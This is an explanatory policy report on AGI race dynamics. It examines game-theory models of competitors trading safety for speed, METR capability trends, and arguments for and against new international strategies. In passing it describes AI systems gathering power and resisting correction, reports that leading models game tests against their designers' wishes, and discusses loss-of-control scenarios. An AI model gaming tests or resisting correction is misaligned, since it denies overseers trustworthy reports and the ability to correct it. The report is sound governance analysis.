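# Does building AGI safely require a new global strategy?

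## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of national power. Some of the people leading this work think AGI could be catastrophic for humanity. They continue partly because they expect someone less careful would build it if they stopped.

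A company or state may judge AGI dangerous and still build it because it expects others to. Every competitor can reason this way at once, and each decision to go ahead confirms what the others expected. Governments already have ways to manage dangerous products and weapons, such as regulation, lawsuits, export controls, deterrence, and treaties. Are those enough for AGI, or does the competition to build it call for a new kind of strategy?

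### Terms and dangers

The definition of AGI above follows Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China. Some writers set the bar lower, and a few think AGI has already arrived, so disagreements about when it arrives are partly about what the term means. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They argue that it could follow AGI quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same.

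An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes the risk that people survive but can never again decide their own future. That could happen through loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The main technical defence is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

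Alignment is hard because developers do not write a model's goals into it as they would write a rule into ordinary software. They train the model by rewarding outputs that score well, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they meant. Money, computers, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather power and resist correction. There is already evidence for the first step in this argument. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that leading models tend to put a good score on a test ahead of their designers' wishes. Its main example is an attack in July 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People dispute how often power-seeking would follow.

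Misuse is a separate danger, because an AI system can do what its user wants when the user wants to do harm. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, ask readers to picture an AGI in place of WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through computers worldwide in 2017. Better alignment gives little protection against malicious users and may give them a more dependable tool.

### AI at the end of 2026

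METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by measuring each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in a set, then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

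In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of largely software tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 110 days. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The horizon grows about sevenfold in a year at the January rate and about tenfold at the November rate.

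The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building better AI. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They credit AI with perhaps 80% of the speed-up,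 though they call that figure uncertain (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). They saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

Humans still direct the research, and the AI mostly assists them. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The pace of progress has only doubled, which suggests that either people overrate the AI's help or something else, such as computing power for experiments, holds the research back. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

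OpenAI's figures are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic.

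Those figures imply a horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research work, compared with METR's 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is growing and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

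The same models can do extraordinary work in other areas. In November, Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, which settled perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even the sceptics' evidence shows fairly fast progress. On OpenAI's modest figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks still doubled in seven months.

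Expectations have changed with these results. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, told people in November that he saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. Mother Jones notes that his view is an outlier even among those who fear extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of years.

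### The main actors

The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips they all depend on.

The U.S. and Chinese governments matter as customers, regulators and rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. It is uncertain how far China's government shares that aim. Not all of the companies want the race. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

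### What would count as new

Governments and companies have six familiar tools.

- Company safety policies are rules that a developer sets for itself, for example that it will add safeguards once a model reaches some level of capability.
- Product regulation sets standards that a product must meet before or after it goes on sale.
- Liability lets people whom a product harms sue its maker, so that the maker has a financial reason to take care.
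- Export controls keep sensitive goods from rivals, as American limits on sales of advanced chips to China do.
- Deterrence discourages an act by threatening a costly response.
- Arms control commits states to limits on weapons, usually with some means of checking.

Most of these tools act on something finished, such as a product on sale, a shipment or a missile. Some of the danger in AGI may come earlier. The models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were internal and unreleased, so a rule about what the company may sell would not have covered them. Three measures would go further than the familiar tools usually do, and they are the best candidates for something fundamentally new.

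Regulators delay particular drugs and reactors, and in the 1970s biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, but no government has tried to limit the pace of a general-purpose technology so that safety work can keep up.

Another is inspection inside private companies. This has precedents, since bank examiners read confidential books and international inspectors visit civilian nuclear and chemical plants. AI inspectors would have to look at unreleased models and research secrets, and they might answer to an international body that includes rival states. Anthropic allows a small version of this by giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but as Mother Jones points out, companies decide for themselves whether to grant it.

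The last is international control before a disaster. Nuclear arms control came after Hiroshima, and the ban on using chemical weapons came after the First World War. States have occasionally acted before a disaster, as when they agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, but those lasers had little commercial value and few armies badly wanted them.

This report calls a measure new if governments have never applied it to a profitable, general-purpose civilian technology that their rivals are also pursuing. If "new" required that nobody had ever done anything similar, almost no strategy would qualify. By the report's test, the limit on pace and the early international control are new in kind, while inspection mostly extends existing practice. A strategy that needs none of the three is a better use of existing tools, even if its supporters call it new.

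### The question before 2024

All three ideas had been published by February 2018, when the International Telecommunication Union's journal published an article by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy. They sorted the likely builders of AGI into states, companies and rogue actors, and drew on an early mathematical model of rival teams that skimp on safety in order to win. They argued that mutually assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would perish, would not be enough among states with AGI, since an AGI might find ways to wreck a rival's economy or power grid without a missile launch. They preferred a single AGI project under a United Nations agency, modelled on the International Space Station and chartered by treaty. For a world not ready for that, they proposed a watchdog with legal authority to freeze or end unlawful programmes. They doubted that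 states would create the watchdog, because they thought it easier to unite people to build something than to set up a body that forbids things.

Yampolskiy also contributed to the white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. About fifty people attended, including staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In the paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues made milder proposals. They recommended that governments and developers start cooperating early on lower-stakes matters, so that precedents and working relationships would exist when the stakes rose. This assumed there would be time to build trust. They also raised the possibility of turning a race in capabilities into a race in security, predictability and control.

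In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not commit them to any action, so by the middle of 2023 the leading developers had publicly acknowledged the danger but had not agreed on how to address it.

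### Five strategies

The proposals since then fall into five groups.

1. Rely on existing tools: governments apply regulation, liability, market incentives and export controls to AI as they do to other technologies, and strengthen them as problems appear.
2. Win first: a careful company or a democratic country reaches AGI ahead of its rivals and uses the lead to make the technology safe and to set the terms for everyone else.
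3. Deter by threat of sabotage: states make clear that they will disable any rival's bid for superintelligence, so that nobody tries.
4. Slow down together: the leading developers and their governments agree to hold capability gains to a pace that safety work can match, without stopping development.
5. Contain the technology by international agreement: states limit who may build the most dangerous AI and how far anyone may take it, and they inspect one another and enforce the limits.

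## Why competition and dual use may push everyone towards unsafe choices

The five strategies differ partly because their supporters disagree about how hard it is to be careful in a race. The argument that competition makes AGI more dangerous rests on four conditions, none of which requires anyone to be reckless.

1. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a builder could spend on getting ahead.
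2. Arriving first is worth much more than arriving second.
3. If an AI system escapes control, everyone suffers, whoever built it.
4. No competitor can be sure that the others will hold back.

Under these conditions, a builder that slows down lowers its chance of winning, and a less careful rival may get there first and cause the disaster it hoped to avoid. Each builder trims its precautions a little, the others respond, and all of them end up taking risks that none would take alone. Researchers have turned this argument into mathematical models. The models rely on assumed numbers, so their results are not forecasts of disaster. They are more useful for working out which conditions matter most and what would have to change for competitors to be more careful.

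### How much safety a lead can buy

Much of the later work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

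A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, is then about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, because a higher level would give the second team a reason to take bigger risks and overtake it.

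For example, if Δ = 0.2, the lead is worth a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 1 has the same effect. A country could therefore make the race safer by pulling further ahead, unless the way it does so makes its rival more hostile in the same proportion.

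Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If capabilities are public, skill and caution have equal scope to affect the result, and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can also increase the risk of disaster. In their model, when two bitter rivals compete and skill can matter twice as much as caution, the risk is zero if neither team knows how capable anyone is, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to weigh the possible gain against the cases where cutting corners wouldn't help.

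This result about information is less secure than the results about enmity and leads. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found in *Information Hazards in AI Races* that public knowledge of capabilities helps when capability matters less to who wins. Lower enmity, by contrast, reduces risk in all three information settings that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

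### When racing pays whatever the rival does

A second model comes from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents harms ranging from misuse to loss of control.

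Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the outcome depends on whether this gain is larger than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a small shared cost and a large one.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
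|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for the one that accelerates, 26 for the careful one | 44 for the one that accelerates, −4 for the careful one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does (74 beats 60, and 50 beats 26). So both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if they were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful is worth little, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other to keep its promise.

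When the cost is 40, a country does best by copying the other. If the other is careful, being careful yields 60 and accelerating yields 44. If the other accelerates, accelerating yields 20 and being careful yields −4. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Other writers call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or an assurance game, because each country would choose to be careful if it were assured that the other would too.

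In the assurance game, a very high cost makes mutual restraint a stable outcome, but racing remains stable too. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost in this model, so the other loses nothing further by joining in. Abraham and colleagues mention that the result could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added a cost of more than 24, it would hold back even if its rival were already racing.

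### Why a greater danger may not slow anyone down

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger may not make competitors wait. Tan models two powers close to deploying AGI. Whichever deploys first pays a development cost, I. With probability π its AGI is aligned and it gains a prize, V. Otherwise the AGI is misaligned and both powers suffer a loss, D. In the simplest version, the second power gets none of the prize.

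- Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Going second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a power compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Let the development cost be 1, the chance of alignment 50% and the loss from disaster 20. Going first is better than going second once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is only worth its risks once the prize is worth more than 22. If the prize is worth 10, going first has an expected value of −6 and going second −10, so each power rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the "suicide region". If the loss from disaster rises from 20 to 200, the upper end moves to 202 but the lower end stays at 2, so the greater danger doesn't make either power wait longer.

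Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so the full harm of nuclear war is a reason not to strike. But a state that doesn't deploy AGI could still be harmed by its rival's mistakes.

This comparison leaves out the case where nobody deploys. In the example, that would be worth 0 to each power, which is better than both −6 and −10, so a power that expected its rival to wait would wait too. This makes the suicide region an assurance game, in which Tan openly assumes that neither power can count on the other to wait. Tan's model covers a race already under way, where a rival's acceleration is the default, while RAND's covers the point at which countries can still choose. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that restraint is much easier to arrange early.

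Tan then considers the case where each power believes it is more careful than its rival. The risk of disaster no longer cancels out, and going first brings an extra benefit equal to D, the loss from a disaster, multiplied by the difference in safety. If a power puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%, and the loss is 20, the extra benefit is 2, which is more than the whole development cost. That power would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who have each justified competing as a way to keep AGI out of less careful hands, though they cannot all be the most careful, even if they are all sincere.

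Developers can make unsafe choices even with good intentions and no race. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who all care only about the common good. Each can take an action that affects everyone, and each may misjudge whether it would do more good than harm. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, so the action happens more often than it should. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them deploys it. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same pool, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would lie between 10% and 65%. The paper recommends a principle of conformity, which discourages agents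 from acting on their own judgement alone. Competition works against this principle because it rewards whoever acts first.

### Why restraint can look like disarmament

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. A model that helps chemists design medicines can also help someone design a poison, and one that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. The same chips can run either kind of work, and their owner can switch between them within hours. A rival building a large data centre may not have decided whether to use it for hospitals or the army, and a government watching the construction therefore cannot tell which it is for.

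International relations scholars call the result a security dilemma. Abraham and colleagues describe how countries that try to protect themselves end up threatening others, especially when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike. Each side then has to plan for the worst. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

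A country that slows its AI work for safety's sake may therefore seem to be giving up military strength. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes the argument that superior power has long deterred attack, so safety checks that delay the technology leave a country exposed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number that reflects how intense the rivalry is. Under this formula, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that the competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma.

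That formula has no term for disaster, and the prisoner's dilemma results partly from that omission. Under the formula, if both countries give up the same amount of capability and each gives equal weight to its own strength and its rival's, neither becomes less secure, so the loss comes only from pausing alone.

Dual use also means that a country gives up more by holding back. Nuclear weapons have no use in hospitals or offices, so a country can limit its warheads without giving up economic growth. AI is a general-purpose technology, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out, and some of the research it reviews models AI competition as both an arms race and a patent race. A country that holds back may therefore lose both military strength and income.

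How far this defeats any agreement depends on what the agreement would limit. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) borrow two questions from earlier work on arms control: whether outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI in general has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman think arms control for all of it is unlikely to work.

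They are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence alone. They expect that building it would require the very largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and no country's economy depends on superintelligence yet. They accept that developers might not need such large data centres if they learned to spread training across many sites or to use far fewer chips. They give less weight to the problem that superintelligence could grow out of ordinary commercial development, since AI already speeds up research inside the companies that sell it. The largest data centres would then serve both purposes, and it would be hard to tell a superintelligence project from commercial work.

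### How people behave in a small race

There is little direct evidence on whether real people act as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people compete in pairs in a simple race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

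Unsafe choices were common even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one.

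The researchers looked for these results after their planned tests had failed, so the results need repeating. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker than the effect of the opponent's last move and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Players who took chances also endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the shared disaster at the centre of Tan's argument. It does support the narrower idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, as they would in an assurance game.

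### What survives when the assumptions change

All three models assume that there is a single winner and that haste makes disaster more likely. RAND and Tan also treat each country as one decision-maker that controls its companies. These assumptions may all be wrong to some degree.

The size of the winner's advantage matters in every model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger falls as rivals mind each other's success less. In RAND's model, a smaller gap between first and second place reduces the gain from accelerating. In the example from Tan's model, the prize at which the powers start to rush rises from 2 to 10 if the power that finishes second gets 40% of it, and neither has any reason to rush if they share it equally. So the pressure to race depends on how strongly rivals believe the winner will dominate, whether or not they are right.

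A race without a clear winner adds danger because more than one developer may build AGI. If two developers each run an independent 15% risk of disaster, the combined risk is about 28%. In a related result from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's choices affect safety.

Competition between companies makes the problem harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which is close to Tan's result but involves no states. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would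 not end this kind of race unless each government could also restrain its own companies. Governments may not be more cautious than companies, as President Trump's opposition to the companies' proposed slowdown suggests.

The models would change most if rushing did not add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention that countries' strategies might then change, but do not work out how. In RAND's model, competitors would still race, but racing would not leave them worse off, since they would bear the same shared harm at any speed, so a joint slowdown would have little point. The case for not building AGI at all could be stronger, though, because the danger would come from the technology itself and going slower would not reduce it. RAND's model does not cover that option, since it assumes that somebody will build AGI.

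In a longer version of RAND's model, countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can punish the other's cheating by accelerating from then on. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development is reasonably beneficial in the meantime. It becomes fragile as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. Given the doubling times METR reports, the time before AGI could be short.

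*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Unlike in Tan's result, a large danger does restrain the firms, because they can respond to each other along the way. The findings also suggest that secrecy matters when a company's most capable models are internal, as at Anthropic.

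### How much trust is enough

Extinction would also kill whoever won the race, so a rational competitor should count it in full. This is why a shared risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In that game, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. The probability has to be greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss. In RAND's example the gain is 24, so the country needs to be more than 60% confident in its rival if the shared loss is 40, but only more than 10% confident if the loss is 240. If the loss is below 24, no amount of confidence is enough, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

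Katzke and Futerman make the same point with an example in which two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its formulas give the thresholds below for two equally capable states. Each threshold is how many times larger the harm from losing control must be than the benefit of winning safely.

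| Setting | Both pause if each expects the other to | Each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, the result is harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, capability largely decides who wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two numbers in each row, the states are in an assurance game. Racing is the only stable outcome below the lower number, and pausing is the only stable outcome above the higher one. Almost anyone who took extinction seriously would put the danger well above 8.9. But Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger as they perceive it. They point to surveys, expert warnings and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived danger is rising, though they accept that competition still dominates relations between the major powers.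 A state that is behind may race even when the leader would rather pause, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up.

Whether a choice is rational also depends on what states value. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build. With the same probabilities, they will not build if they expect China to keep control of its system and think extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

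*Why AGI is not like climate change (2025)* argues that the race to AGI will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but the damage accumulates visibly, the same countries meet repeatedly, and the rewards for cheating shrink as the fish run out. With AGI, a lead may grow over time, there may be only one round, and a rival's progress is mostly hidden. Each side keeps believing that it could win everything if it alone raced.

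The same essay contains the strongest reply to its own argument. A competitor wins everything only if its AGI is aligned, and racing makes alignment less likely. If racers would probably lose control of what they built, the prize for racing alone is mostly an illusion, and the competitors are in an assurance game. They will act accordingly only once enough of them believe this and each knows that the others believe it too. Clear evidence of alignment failures could produce that belief.

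## The case that existing tools are enough

Many people who follow AI closely doubt that it calls for a new kind of strategy. Some expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary policymaking to keep up. Some security scholars think nuclear weapons will keep preventing conquest, whoever builds AGI first. Others accept that AI could help people do great harm but think strengthening society's defences will work better than trying to stop the technology from spreading. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

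### Slow effects and ordinary policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have large effects, comparing it to electricity and the internet, which both transformed society. But they object to the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

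Their prediction rests on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan describes these stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products such as an AI code editor, individuals start using the products for simple tasks, and people later adapt their habits more deeply. A model's test scores measure progress at the first stage and are weak evidence of whether the products are useful. Epoch AI's tests of leading models on its own work support this.

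Narayanan and Kapoor defended their position again in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs. American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in occupations that looked easy to automate. But he worries much more about safety than they do.

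Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator. But they argue that defenders can gain as much from a new capability as attackers do. Automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. These tools came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

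Existing tools could fall short if recursive self-improvement made AI progress much faster than institutions can follow. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that runaway improvement would need implausible growth rates, because good ideas become harder to find and one slow step can hold up the whole process. Rendall and colleagues disagree with the paper but count it among the strongest sceptical pieces. Evidence from Anthropic partly supports Thorstad, since progress there has sped up far less than employees' estimates of their own productivity would suggest, but METR's researchers saw no clear bottleneck ahead.

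Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to weigh the downsides of restrictions. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it takes effect before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes justified, but think the justification must be stronger the more of these features a measure has.

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear non-proliferation to show how much effort it takes to stop a technology from spreading. That effort has included a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and a capable rival can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would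 have to license new models, restrict open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and limit online access to the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect non-proliferation to become more demanding with each generation of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get AI-assisted security testing, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better. These measures help wherever the threat comes from. But they need Congress, federal agencies and thousands of local bodies to work together, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the United States does badly. Restrictions are tempting because a president can impose them alone. The case for resilience therefore depends on the government getting better at cooperation it has neglected, while AI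 keeps advancing.

### Why a lead may not bring dominance

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes that whoever gets AGI first could dominate everyone else. His argument appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND.

Before nuclear weapons, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army to be able to threaten its population with destruction, so a large economy and a large army made a country safer. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side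 bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. AGI might make its owner much richer and better armed, but a nuclear-armed rival that cared more could still outbid it.

A state could escape it only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A successful strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent planner would have no data to estimate the chance of success. The target could add decoys, or choose its movements by tossing a coin, which an adversary would lack the information to predict. It could also protect its command systems by cutting them off from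 outside networks and using code tables printed on paper.

A perfect missile shield would also not be enough, because a state can deliver a bomb by other means, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hiding them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence have already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks that only something like mind control could reliably defeat all these countermeasures, and that would threaten a country more seriously than the loss of its missiles.

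If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less than many competitors assume. In the earlier example from RAND's model, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 6 when the value of second place rises from 20 to 80. A shared cost of 10 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The Institute for Law & AI reaches a similar conclusion by considering nuclear deterrence. It argues that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security no matter who wins.

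The protection has limits. Fearon accepts that an early lead could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Companies would also keep competing for the commercial rewards.

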